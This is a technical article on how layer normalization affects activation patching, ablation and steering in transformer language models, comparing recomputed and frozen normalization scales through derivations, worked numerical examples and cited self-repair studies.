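# Recomputed and frozen normalization in activation patching, path patching and steering

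## The residual stream, layer normalization and the interventions made on them

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, use layer normalization, which divides a vector of numbers by a measure of its size before the next part of the network uses it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a trained network compute, often modify one of these vectors during a run to see how the output changes. Others make the same kind of change to steer a model's behavior. Almost any such change alters the vector's length, so later normalization steps divide by different numbers and rescale the whole vector, including the parts the researcher did not mean to change.

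After changing the residual stream, a researcher can let layer normalization recompute its divisors or hold them at the values they had before the change. The two procedures can give different estimates of how much a given part of the model matters.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The components of each layer take their input from the stream and add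 their output back to it, and the stream itself does no computing.

Attention heads and MLPs add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head uses the vectors at the current and earlier positions to compute a weight for each, applies a linear map to the weighted mix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Information moves from one token to another through the heads. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's dimensions.

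After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters often track a logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate token minus that of another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name.

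The model applies a normalization before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding. Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, a logit would split exactly into one term from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP if there were no final normalization.

### Where the normalization sits

Most current models use the pre-norm block. Write $h$ for the residual stream entering a layer and $\mathrm{LN}$ for the normalization. The block, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, set it out, computes

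$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\text{mid}})),$$

and after the last layer the logits are the unembedding applied to $\mathrm{LN}(h_{\text{final}})$. Each sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream. The stream itself never goes through the normalization on its way up the model, and the sublayer's output joins the unnormalized version.

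A change to the residual stream stays in it at full size, so it is part of the input to every later normalization. GPT-2 small has 25 normalizations, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the unembedding. A change made right after the sixth layer goes through 13 of them at its own token position, and through more at later positions once attention heads have carried some of it there.

It also means that the stream can grow without limit. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, note that the length of residual stream vectors often rises by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers. An added vector that would dominate the stream in an early layer may therefore be small relative to the stream in a late one.

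The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explained why designers moved away from this. At the start of training, post-norm produces large gradients near the output, so training needs a slow warm-up to stay stable, while normalizing inside the block gives well-behaved gradients.

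Of the 16 open-weight models that Srivastava and Kanan examined, twelve are pre-norm. Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B use peri-norm, which normalizes each sublayer's input and output, $h + \mathrm{LN}(f(\mathrm{LN}(h)))$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives the same formula and cites findings that peri-norm keeps the stream's magnitude more regular. The two OLMo 2 models normalize only each sublayer's output, $h + \mathrm{LN}(f(h))$. Their attention layers and MLPs receive the raw stream, and the division acts on what they write, so an argument about the scale a layer reads through does not carry over to them unchanged. A few recent designs replace the plain addition with a learned combination of earlier layers' outputs, so the stream is no longer a simple sum.

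### What the normalization computes

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the method now known as LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, in the form that current transformers use, it is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the entries of this vector alone, at a single token position. The model learns the gain vector $\gamma$ and bias vector $\beta$ in training and applies the same ones to every input. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

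Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) suspected that LayerNorm's benefit came from the division and that the centering was unnecessary. In their experiments, RMSNorm, which omits the centering, performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm.

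The normalization scale, $S$, is the denominator, which is $\sigma$ for LayerNorm and $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ for RMSNorm. Ignoring $\epsilon$, it equals the Euclidean length of the vector (after centering, for LayerNorm) divided by $\sqrt d$. Each normalization in the model has its own $S$ at every token position, and these values change with the input.

Multiplying the input by a positive constant $c$ leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, because the root mean square of $cx$ is $c$ times that of $x$ and the constant cancels. The same holds for LayerNorm, where the mean, the deviations from it and $\sigma$ all scale by $c$. The sublayer therefore receives only the direction of the stream. The $\epsilon$ makes this slightly inexact, and a negative constant would flip the sign of the normalized vector because $S$ is always positive. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language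 Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes centering as a projection onto a subspace, after which the division places the vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$.

The length of the residual stream affects a pre-norm model as a whole, even though it doesn't change the result of any single normalization. Suppose someone doubles the stream at one position halfway through the model. The next sublayer gets the same normalized input from that position as before. If it produces the same output, that output is added to a stream twice as long, so its relative contribution is halved. The stream then points in a different direction than it would have, and later layers receive different normalized inputs.

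### Dividing by a fixed number and dividing by the vector's own size

A function is linear if applying it to a sum gives the sum of the separate results. Division by a fixed number is linear, since $(a+b)/S = a/S + b/S$, but division by the vector's own size is not.

If one head contributes $a = (3, 0)$ to a two-entry stream and another contributes $b = (0, 4)$, their sum is $(3, 4)$. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 divides this sum by its root mean square, about 3.54, to give about $(0.85, 1.13)$. With the divisor fixed at that value, the normalized vector splits exactly into the two contributions, with $a$ accounting for the 0.85 and $b$ for the 1.13. Normalizing the contributions separately gives each its own divisor, and the results, about $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, do not add up to the vector the model computed. If $b$ is removed and the model normalizes what remains, the first entry rises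 from 0.85 to 1.41 even though $a$ is unchanged.

The division is the only nonlinear step in layer normalization. Elhage and colleagues show in an appendix that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, which deletes the vector's component along the direction whose entries are all equal. The gain is a diagonal matrix and the bias is a constant, so both can be folded into the weights of the neighboring layer. That leaves one number per normalization and position, which multiplies every contribution by the same factor. Layer normalization computes this number from the current vector, whereas batch normalization, an older method, uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance once training ends, which makes the whole operation linear.

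### Patching, ablating and steering

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the usual procedure with factual recall. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, say, one MLP. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace that MLP's output with the saved one, let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for every MLP shows where the identity of the landmark matters. The method does not pick out components that deal only with what the prompts share, such as being English sentences about where a landmark stands.

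The clean run is the model's ordinary computation on the Colosseum prompt, and the intervened run is the same computation with the activation overwritten. (Patching papers often use "clean" more narrowly, for the prompt that elicits the behavior under study.) The Louvre prompt only supplies the replacement activation. When normalization is frozen, the scales come from the clean run, not from the Louvre run.

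Ablation measures the effect of removing a component's contribution, and researchers disagree somewhat about what should replace it. Zero ablation substitutes the zero vector. Wang and colleagues found this noisy and point out that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Their reference set consisted of sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammatical information but not the information about who gave what to whom. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, usually an unrelated one. Its advantage is that the replacement is a vector the component really does produce. All three methods generally change the length of the stream vector.

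Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which patches one component's output only along chosen paths to a chosen later component. This lets an experimenter distinguish the first component's direct influence on the later one from influence that passes through other heads.

Steering adds a vector to the stream and replaces nothing:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A common way to get $v$ is to collect the stream at some layer on texts that show a concept and on texts that do not, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze this method. People have used such vectors to change how readily a model refuses requests and how much it flatters the user. If $\alpha$ is too small, steering has little effect, and if it is too large, the model's output becomes incoherent.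 The method sets no upper limit on $\alpha$, so steering can lengthen the stream vector far more than swapping one head's output usually does.

### Recomputed or frozen

An experimenter who patches, ablates or steers typically overwrites one array in memory and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Each later normalization then calculates $S$ from the vector it receives. This is recomputed normalization, and it is the default.

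To freeze the scales, the experimenter runs the clean input, stores $S$ for every relevant normalization and token position, and then divides by the stored values in the intervened run. With LayerNorm, the experimenter may also store the mean $\mu$ and subtract it, which makes it a full freeze. With no intervention, a frozen run reproduces the clean run exactly. After an intervention, a frozen run feeds the sublayers vectors whose length no longer matches the radius of the sphere described above, and such inputs never occurred in training.

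Using the clean run's own scales is a much milder change than replacing the scales with constants for all inputs. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced each divisor in the GPT-2 family with a single average value. Doing this to every normalization at once broke the models beyond repair. Removing the normalizations one at a time, with further training after each removal, produced models with only slightly higher loss than the originals. These new models need no freezing, but freezing is still an approximation in ordinary models, and Baroni and colleagues list several interpretability projects that rely on it.

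Freezing $S$ makes the contributions of heads and MLPs to a later layer's input, or to a logit, add up, so the experimenter can change one without rescaling the others. But in the real model, changing one does rescale the others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this matters by ablating attention heads while holding the outputs of all later components at their clean values, with the final normalization factor either frozen or free to change. Leaving it free recovered a significant part of the logit lost to ablation. They had expected later heads and MLPs to be responsible for nearly all such compensation, and they note that researchers often treat normalization as a technicality.

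Freezing can also be hard to define when a steered model generates text. The unsteered model would usually have written something else, so there is no clean run with matching token positions to take the scales from. The experimenter can create one by running the unsteered model on the steered model's text, but recomputing the scales doesn't require this extra decision.

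## How an intervention changes the scale of every later layer normalization

Take one layer normalization at one token position. In the clean run it receives a vector $x$, and an earlier intervention adds $d$ to it. If the model uses LayerNorm, both stand for the vectors after centering. For patching and ablation, $d$ is the replacement activation minus the original one, and for steering it is $\alpha v$. (The formulas above used $d$ for the number of entries in a vector. From here on that number is $n$.) Ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$, the scale is proportional to the vector's length, so the recomputed scale $S'$ follows from

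$$\|x+d\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot d + \|d\|^2, \qquad \frac{S'}{S} = \frac{\|x+d\|}{\|x\|}.$$

The normalized vector goes from $x/S$ to $(x+d)/S'$. Subtracting one from the other and writing everything in units of the clean scale gives

$$\frac{x+d}{S'} - \frac{x}{S} = \underbrace{\frac{S}{S'}\cdot\frac{d}{S}}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\frac{x}{S}}_{\text{rescaling term}}.$$

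The direct term is the intervention multiplied by the scale ratio. The rescaling term is a multiple of the clean normalized vector, so it enlarges or shrinks everything already in the stream. Freezing the scale sets the ratio to 1, which removes the rescaling term and leaves $d/S$.

The recomputed vector is therefore $S/S'$ times the frozen one, so at a single normalization the two procedures give the next layer vectors that differ only in length.

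### A worked example

Let $x = (3,4)$ be the clean stream and $d = (0,-1)$ the change the intervention adds. The scale here is the vector's length, omitting a factor of $\sqrt n$ that both runs share. The clean length is 5, and the normalized vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. After the intervention the stream is $(3,3)$, with length 4.24, so the ratio of the clean scale to the new one is $5/4.24 \approx 1.18$.

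A later component that responds only to the second coordinate gets 0.8 in the clean run, 0.6 with the scale frozen and 0.707 with the scale recomputed, so recomputing offsets a little over half of the drop. A component that responds only to the first coordinate, which the intervention did not change, gets 0.6 both in the clean run and with the scale frozen. It gets 0.707 with the scale recomputed, and the rescaling term accounts for the whole increase.

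The two procedures can also disagree about the sign of an effect. If $d$ is instead $(-0.1, -2)$, the intervention removes a little of the first coordinate and half of the second. With the scale frozen, the first coordinate falls from 0.6 to 0.58. With the scale recomputed, it rises to 0.82, because the stream is much shorter. An experimenter tracking that coordinate would conclude from the frozen run that the removed vector had raised it slightly, and from the recomputed run that the vector had lowered it.

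*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) argues that pre-norm makes independent subspaces of the stream interfere through their shared normalization factor, and that linear attention layers then cannot separate them. The first coordinate's behavior is an example of this interference.

Rushing and Nanda derive the same identity for a logit. They take a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel, so that the head's output reaches nothing except the final stream. If $\mathrm{DE}$ is the head's direct effect at the clean scale, then

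$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

The rescaling term multiplies the full logit, which is usually much larger than any one head's contribution, so even a ratio close to 1 can matter. If two candidate tokens are 10 logits apart, a scale ratio of 1.02 alone widens the gap by 0.2 logits. Heads in these models often count as important once their direct effect exceeds 1 logit.

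### When the scale rises and when it falls

The scale rises whenever $2\,x\cdot d + \|d\|^2$ is positive. Because $\|d\|^2$ is always positive, a change $d$ that is perpendicular to the stream or points partly along it lengthens the stream. A change that points against the stream shortens it only if the change is small enough. The table gives the scale ratio $S/S'$ for a few cases.

| Length of $d$ relative to $x$ | Cosine with $x$: −0.5 | Cosine with $x$: 0 | Cosine with $x$: +0.5 |
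|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

When the cosine between $d$ and $x$ is −0.5, the remaining content gains at most 15%, which happens when $d$ is half as long as $x$. If $d$ is longer than that, the stream starts to grow again, and it is back to its original size when $d$ is as long as $x$.

For a small change $d$ of a given length, the effect on LayerNorm's scale depends almost entirely on how closely $d$ aligns with the centered residual stream $x$. *KiteNorm* (2026) gives the derivative of LayerNorm's standard deviation as the centered vector divided by $n\sigma$, so the relative change in scale is about $\|d\|/\|x\|$ times the cosine of the angle between $d$ and $x$. A perpendicular change a tenth as long as $x$ increases the scale by only 0.5%.

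Ablation tends to shorten the stream. Write $x = r + c$, where $c$ is the component's output and $r$ is everything else. Replacing $c$ with zero lowers the squared length by $\|c\|^2 + 2\,r\cdot c$, which is positive unless $c$ points against $r$ strongly enough that $r\cdot c \le -\|c\|^2/2$. Replacing $c$ with another output $c'$ of the same length changes the squared length by $2\,r\cdot(c'-c)$, so the scale falls if $c'$ is less aligned with $r$ than $c$ was.

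Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is the usual case. When a head strongly promotes the correct next token, other components are probably promoting it too, but there is no reason to expect an output taken from unrelated text to do the same. They offer this as a possible intuition, and the scale ratios they measured are mostly consistent with it.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call the effect of normalization zero-sum because enlarging one component's output makes the normalization shrink all the others. By the formula above, this holds when the output's dot product with the rest of the stream is positive or zero. When the dot product is negative, enlarging the output can shorten the stream, which makes the normalization amplify the other components' outputs.

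### Changes parallel to the stream

Suppose $d = kx$ for some $k$ greater than −1. The stream becomes $(1+k)x$, the scale is multiplied by the same factor, and the normalized vector does not change. In the identity, the direct term is $\frac{k}{1+k}\cdot\frac{x}{S}$ and the rescaling term is its negative. If the scale is frozen, the next layer receives an input $1+k$ times as long as usual.

Most changes are only partly parallel to the stream $x$. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write the derivative of RMSNorm as $1/S$ times a projection that deletes the component along $x$, and note that LayerNorm has the same structure once the vector is centered. With a frozen scale, the derivative is $1/S$ times the identity matrix. So for a small intervention, recomputing and freezing differ only in the part of $d$ along $x$, which freezing keeps and recomputing removes. Edin and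 colleagues apply this to backpropagation, treating $\sigma$ as a constant so that the gradient keeps this part.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps $\epsilon$ in the derivative, so a fraction $\epsilon/(s+\epsilon)$ of the parallel part remains, where $s$ is the variance of the entries. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $s$ near 1, this fraction is about 1 in 100,000.

Deleting one random direction out of hundreds has a negligible effect. In GPT-2 small, where the stream has 768 entries, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the stream. But experimenters rarely add or remove random vectors. A head's output is one of the terms that make up $x$, so the two already have some overlap.

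### From one normalization to all the later ones

In a pre-norm model, the skip connections carry $d$ forward unchanged. At a later normalization, the clean stream is $x_k$ and the intervened stream is $x_k + d + e_k$, where $e_k$ is the total change in the outputs of the layers in between. The two-term identity also holds there, with $d + e_k$ in place of $d$ and that normalization's own clean scale. One intervention therefore produces a different scale ratio at every later normalization.

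This is also why a parallel change does not vanish permanently. Jaca and colleagues point out that the skip connection carries forward the component that the projection removes from a sublayer's input. Later writes change the stream's direction, so that component is no longer parallel to it.

The effect is different in the post-norm design of the original transformer. *Transforming Rank* (2026) shows that normalizing a sublayer's input or output leaves the skip connection unchanged, whereas normalizing after the addition acts on the whole sum, including the skip connection. Each normalization in a post-norm model therefore deletes the parallel part of $d$ from the stream itself and divides the remainder by the scale.

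The size of $d$'s effect in later layers is harder to predict. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that normalization weakens a change of fixed size more when the stream has a larger norm, and in pre-norm models the norm usually grows with depth. However, the sublayers can amplify the change that remains, and the paper leaves open whether the product of these factors grows or shrinks in trained models.

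Jaca and colleagues made small changes to a single token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The resulting difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank near the end. Its size in the level stretch was proportional to the size of the original change (a fitted exponent of 0.993), which is good evidence for linear behavior under tiny changes. The experiment doesn't cover replacing a head's whole output, which is a far larger change.

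Attention carries the effect to other token positions. A head at a later position computes its output from attention weights and value vectors, both of which depend on the normalized stream at the position of the intervention. Changing that stream changes the weights, the values or both, so the head writes a different output at its own position, which changes the normalization scales there too. Attention also carries the rescaling term. In the worked example, a head that copies the first coordinate to a later token would copy 18% more of it, even if its attention weights stayed the same.

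In a language model with causal attention, an intervention does not affect earlier positions. At later positions, the experimenter has to decide which scales to freeze. If they freeze only the normalizations at the edited position, the model still recomputes those at later positions.

### Rescaling the stream without turning it

If an intervention multiplies the stream $h$ at one position by a factor $b > 0$ and the next sublayer writes the same output $w$ as before, the stream becomes $bh + w$. This points in the same direction as $h + w/b$, so the relative contribution of the write is $1/b$ of what it would have been. Doubling the stream, for example, halves it.

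For example, a write of length 10 added to a stream of length 100 is 10% of the stream's length. If an intervention lengthens the stream to 120, the same write is 8.3% of it. If the write is perpendicular to the stream, it turns the stream by 4.8 degrees instead of 5.7.

The factor of $1/b$ is exact only for the next write, because later sublayers may respond to the stream's new direction. If they still wrote the same vectors, their combined output would count for $1/b$ as much relative to what the stream held before the rescaling, and that earlier content would keep its advantage up to the unembedding.

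*GeoNorm* (2026) observes that under RMSNorm, dividing the final representation by a scalar has no effect on the output, because the last normalization cancels it. Rescaling halfway through the network, however, changes the relative contributions of early and late layers.

If the normalization scale is frozen, the same intervention makes the next sublayer's input $b$ times as long. A linear sublayer would then write $bw$, and the stream would become $b(h+w)$, with the same balance between old and new content. But real sublayers are nonlinear. In a standard attention head, for example, a query $b$ times as long multiplies the attention scores by $b$, which for $b$ above 1 makes the softmax put more weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Pure rescaling under a freeze therefore changes the input to every later sublayer, whereas in the model's own computation it changes only the size of later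 writes relative to the existing stream.

Most interventions change the residual stream's direction as well as its length, but the same reasoning applies to the change in length. In the worked example, the stream's length fell from 5 to 4.24, so after normalization a later write of unchanged size would be 5/4.24 ≈ 1.18 times as large as it would be without the intervention, which matches the scale ratio.

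### The mean as a second thing to freeze

With LayerNorm, an experimenter can freeze the scale alone or the mean as well. Write $z$ for the vector before centering, $\delta$ for the change to it, $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones, and $\mu(\cdot)$ for the mean of a vector's entries. Before gain and bias, the three options are

$$\underbrace{\frac{z+\delta-\mu(z+\delta)\mathbf 1}{S'}}_{\text{recomputed}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{z+\delta-\mu(z+\delta)\mathbf 1}{S}}_{\text{scale freeze}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{z+\delta-\mu(z)\mathbf 1}{S}}_{\text{full freeze}}.$$

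A scale freeze still subtracts the new mean, while a full freeze subtracts the old one, so the two freezes differ only if $\delta$ has a nonzero mean.

Adding 2 to every entry of $z = (1,2,6)$, which has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, leaves the output of recomputed LayerNorm unchanged at about $(-0.93, -0.46, 1.39)$. A scale freeze gives the same output. A full freeze gives about $(0, 0.46, 2.31)$, so the next layer receives a uniform shift that recomputed LayerNorm would always remove.

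*ReZero is All You Need* (2020) notes that LayerNorm blocks two directions of change at each token, one that shifts the mean and one that changes only the variance. Freezing only the scale lets the variance change through but still blocks the mean shift. Freezing both the mean and the scale lets both through.

Because centering is linear, freezing the scale is enough to make component contributions add up, and it changes the model less than a full freeze does. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) freezes $\sigma$ at its value from the forward pass to split a logit into contributions from each layer. Anthropic's attribution graphs, described in its online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, also freeze the normalization denominators, along with the attention patterns, so that direct interactions between features are linear for a given input. RMSNorm subtracts no mean,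 so a scale freeze and a full freeze are the same.

### A few very large coordinates

The formula for $S'$ treats all coordinates alike, but in many models a few of them account for most of the vector's length. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that fixed coordinates in several large open models are far larger than the rest on nearly every token. In Qwen3-235B, two coordinates of the first token exceed 1,000, and one of them stays large on most other tokens.

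The learned gain on these large coordinates is around 0.006, compared with an average of about 1. A large coordinate therefore increases the normalization scale for all the others but adds very little to the next layer's input. Qiu and colleagues conclude that its main effect is rescaling.

When a few coordinates of the residual stream are very large, they affect which interventions change the normalization scale. Suppose one coordinate is 100 and the others together have length 30, for a total length of 104.4. An ablation that halves the other coordinates shortens the stream to 101.1, so the scale ratio (old length over new) is only 1.03. Without the large coordinate it would have been 2. An ablation that lowers the large coordinate from 100 to 80 gives a ratio of 1.22, which amplifies everything else by 22%. In such a model, recomputing and freezing nearly agree for a component that avoids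 the large coordinates, but can differ a lot for one that writes to them. The cosine between $d$ and $x$ also depends mostly on those few coordinates.

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, measured the rescaling directly, though in a video generator and not a language model. At selected tokens they set the dominant coordinate to a multiple of its largest value anywhere in the video and recorded what the next block wrote:

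- At 2.5 times that value, the attention write at those tokens fell to 0.50 of normal and the feed-forward (MLP) write to 0.52.
- Setting the coordinate to zero raised the writes to between 1.3 and 1.5 times normal.
- At other tokens, in the interior of each frame, the attention write changed to 0.89 and 1.07 times normal respectively, and the feed-forward write barely moved.

The last result fits the account above, in which attention carries a change of scale to other positions. The sizes are specific to that model, and the edits were extreme.

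Qiu and colleagues also tested what happens when a model cannot use large coordinates this way. They trained 2-billion-parameter language models with capped activations. Training diverged with a cap of 100 or lower, while a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. These runs show that training relies on the large values, at least in that architecture, but they don't isolate the scale as the reason. The activation edits in the video model come closer to isolating it.

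### Sublayers with a normalization on the output

In peri-norm models such as Gemma 2, the second normalization divides by the size of the layer's own output before the result joins the stream. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the consequence for attention: whatever a head brings from position $j$ to position $i$ carries a factor of

$$\frac{(1+\gamma_1)(1+\gamma_2)}{\mathrm{RMS}(\hat x_i)\,\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)},$$

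where $x_j$ is the stream at the source, $\hat x_i$ is the combined output of all the heads at the destination, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ belong to the learned gains.

The heads in a layer thus share a divisor computed from their summed output. Gemma 2 2B has eight heads per layer, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the model family. If their outputs at some position were equally long and mutually perpendicular, removing one would shorten the sum by a factor of $\sqrt{7/8}$, and the normalization would enlarge the other seven by 7%. Apart from the effect of the gain, the layer would add a vector of the same length to the stream as before. This rescaling happens inside the layer, before the changed output reaches any later normalization of the stream, so a complete freeze must also keep the scales of the output normalizations fixed.

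The effect of an intervention also depends on whether it comes before or after a layer's second normalization. Halving the whole output of an attention layer before this normalization has no effect, because the division restores the length, but halving it afterwards halves what the layer adds to the residual stream. An average over many inputs is usually shorter than the individual outputs, so the normalization stretches it back to full length if mean ablation is done before the normalization, but not if it is done after. Zero ablation of a whole layer has the same effect in either place, because the normalization turns a zero vector into a zero vector.

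*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a study of how models represent true and false statements, checks whether the layers' additive contributions sum to the change in the residual stream, as they should. Recording each module's output directly works for Qwen and Llama models, but on Gemma 2 it gave a median relative error of 0.94. Recording after Gemma 2's second normalization, which is applied to the module's output, reduced the error to about $10^{-7}$. The mistake is easy to make because `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the attention output in Gemma 2 but the MLP input in Llama and Qwen.

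Vicidomini also decomposes the difference between a true and a false sentence into a change in content at the average scale and a change in scale at the average content. This is a symmetric form of the two-term identity. It treats neither run as the clean one, and it measures the rescaling separately.

OLMo 2 normalizes the output of each sublayer rather than its input, and according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) its attention layers also normalize their queries and keys. Multiplying the residual stream by $b$ at every position leaves the attention weights unchanged and makes the values $b$ times as large, but the output normalization cancels this factor. The attention layer's write to the stream therefore keeps its size and becomes $1/b$ as large relative to the stream, just as in a pre-norm model. If the experimenter freezes the scale used in the output normalization, the write grows by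 a factor of $b$ along with the stream.

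## Activation patching and ablation with normalization recomputed

Nanda writes in *Attribution Patching* (2023) that after a patch the run "continues as normal". That includes recomputing every later normalization scale, so the measured effect combines the experimenter's change with a rescaling of everything else in the stream.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how patching results change with the way the prompt is corrupted, the metric, and whether neighboring layers are patched together. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, one way of corrupting the prompt gave a peak effect two to five times as high as the other. They did not vary how normalization was treated, and the most detailed measurements of that come from work on self-repair.

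### Self-repair in the last layer and elsewhere

Rushing and Nanda define the self-repair of an ablated head as the change in the correct next token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

If nothing in the model reacted to the ablation, the logit and the direct effect would change by the same amount and self-repair would be zero. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The experiments mostly used resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text. That output has almost no direct effect on the correct token, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is close to $-\mathrm{DE}$.

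They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 1 million tokens of The Pile, its training text, and ablated each attention head, one at a time. They repeated the experiment on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Most heads directly affect the correct token's logit at only a few positions in the text, so for the main comparisons they kept the 2% of positions where each head's direct effect was largest. They also shifted the logits at each position to average zero, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

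Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and so did heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This is the paper's most direct evidence about normalization. Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so this is the case that the previous section's logit formula describes, in which only the final normalization can react:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

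Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and ablating the head gives a scale ratio of 1.02. The first term, from rescaling the original logit, is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30. The second, from removing the head's output, is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of the 0.5 that the direct effect alone would predict, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

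When the ablated head is in an earlier layer, the direct effects of later heads and MLPs also change. Rushing and Nanda summed these changes and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization. This remainder averaged about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers.

That figure depends heavily on how they computed it. The fraction repaired can be very large when a head's direct effect on a token is tiny, so they capped each token's fraction at 0 and 100% before averaging. They note that the result could also mean that normalization repairs more than the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens, and they call the metric directional. In one place the paper describes the figure as a share of the self-repair, but the calculation supports reading it as a share of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the model makes up 0.6, of which normalization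 supplies 0.3, normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

The 30% also includes only the effect of the final normalization. When an ablation changes the scale of an earlier normalization, later heads and MLPs receive rescaled inputs and write different outputs, and this accounting attributes the difference to those heads and MLPs rather than to the normalization.

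### How the metric changes the size of the distortion

Suppose the experimenter instead measures the logit difference between the correct token and a rival. The difference is 3, and the head contributes 0.5 to it. With the same scale ratio of 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 and the second is still −0.51, so the difference falls by 0.45. Self-repair is now 0.05 instead of 0.29, although the head, the ablation and the ratio are the same.

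The rescaling term multiplies the quantity the experimenter tracks, so the term is smaller when that quantity is smaller. A single logit includes everything that makes the token plausible in general, such as being a name where the sentence needs one, and much of that cancels when the experimenter subtracts the rival token's logit.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for related reasons. They argue that a component can easily add a fixed amount to it but cannot easily multiply it by 1.5. Layer normalization is an exception, because a component that changes the length of the residual stream multiplies the difference, though usually by a factor close to 1.

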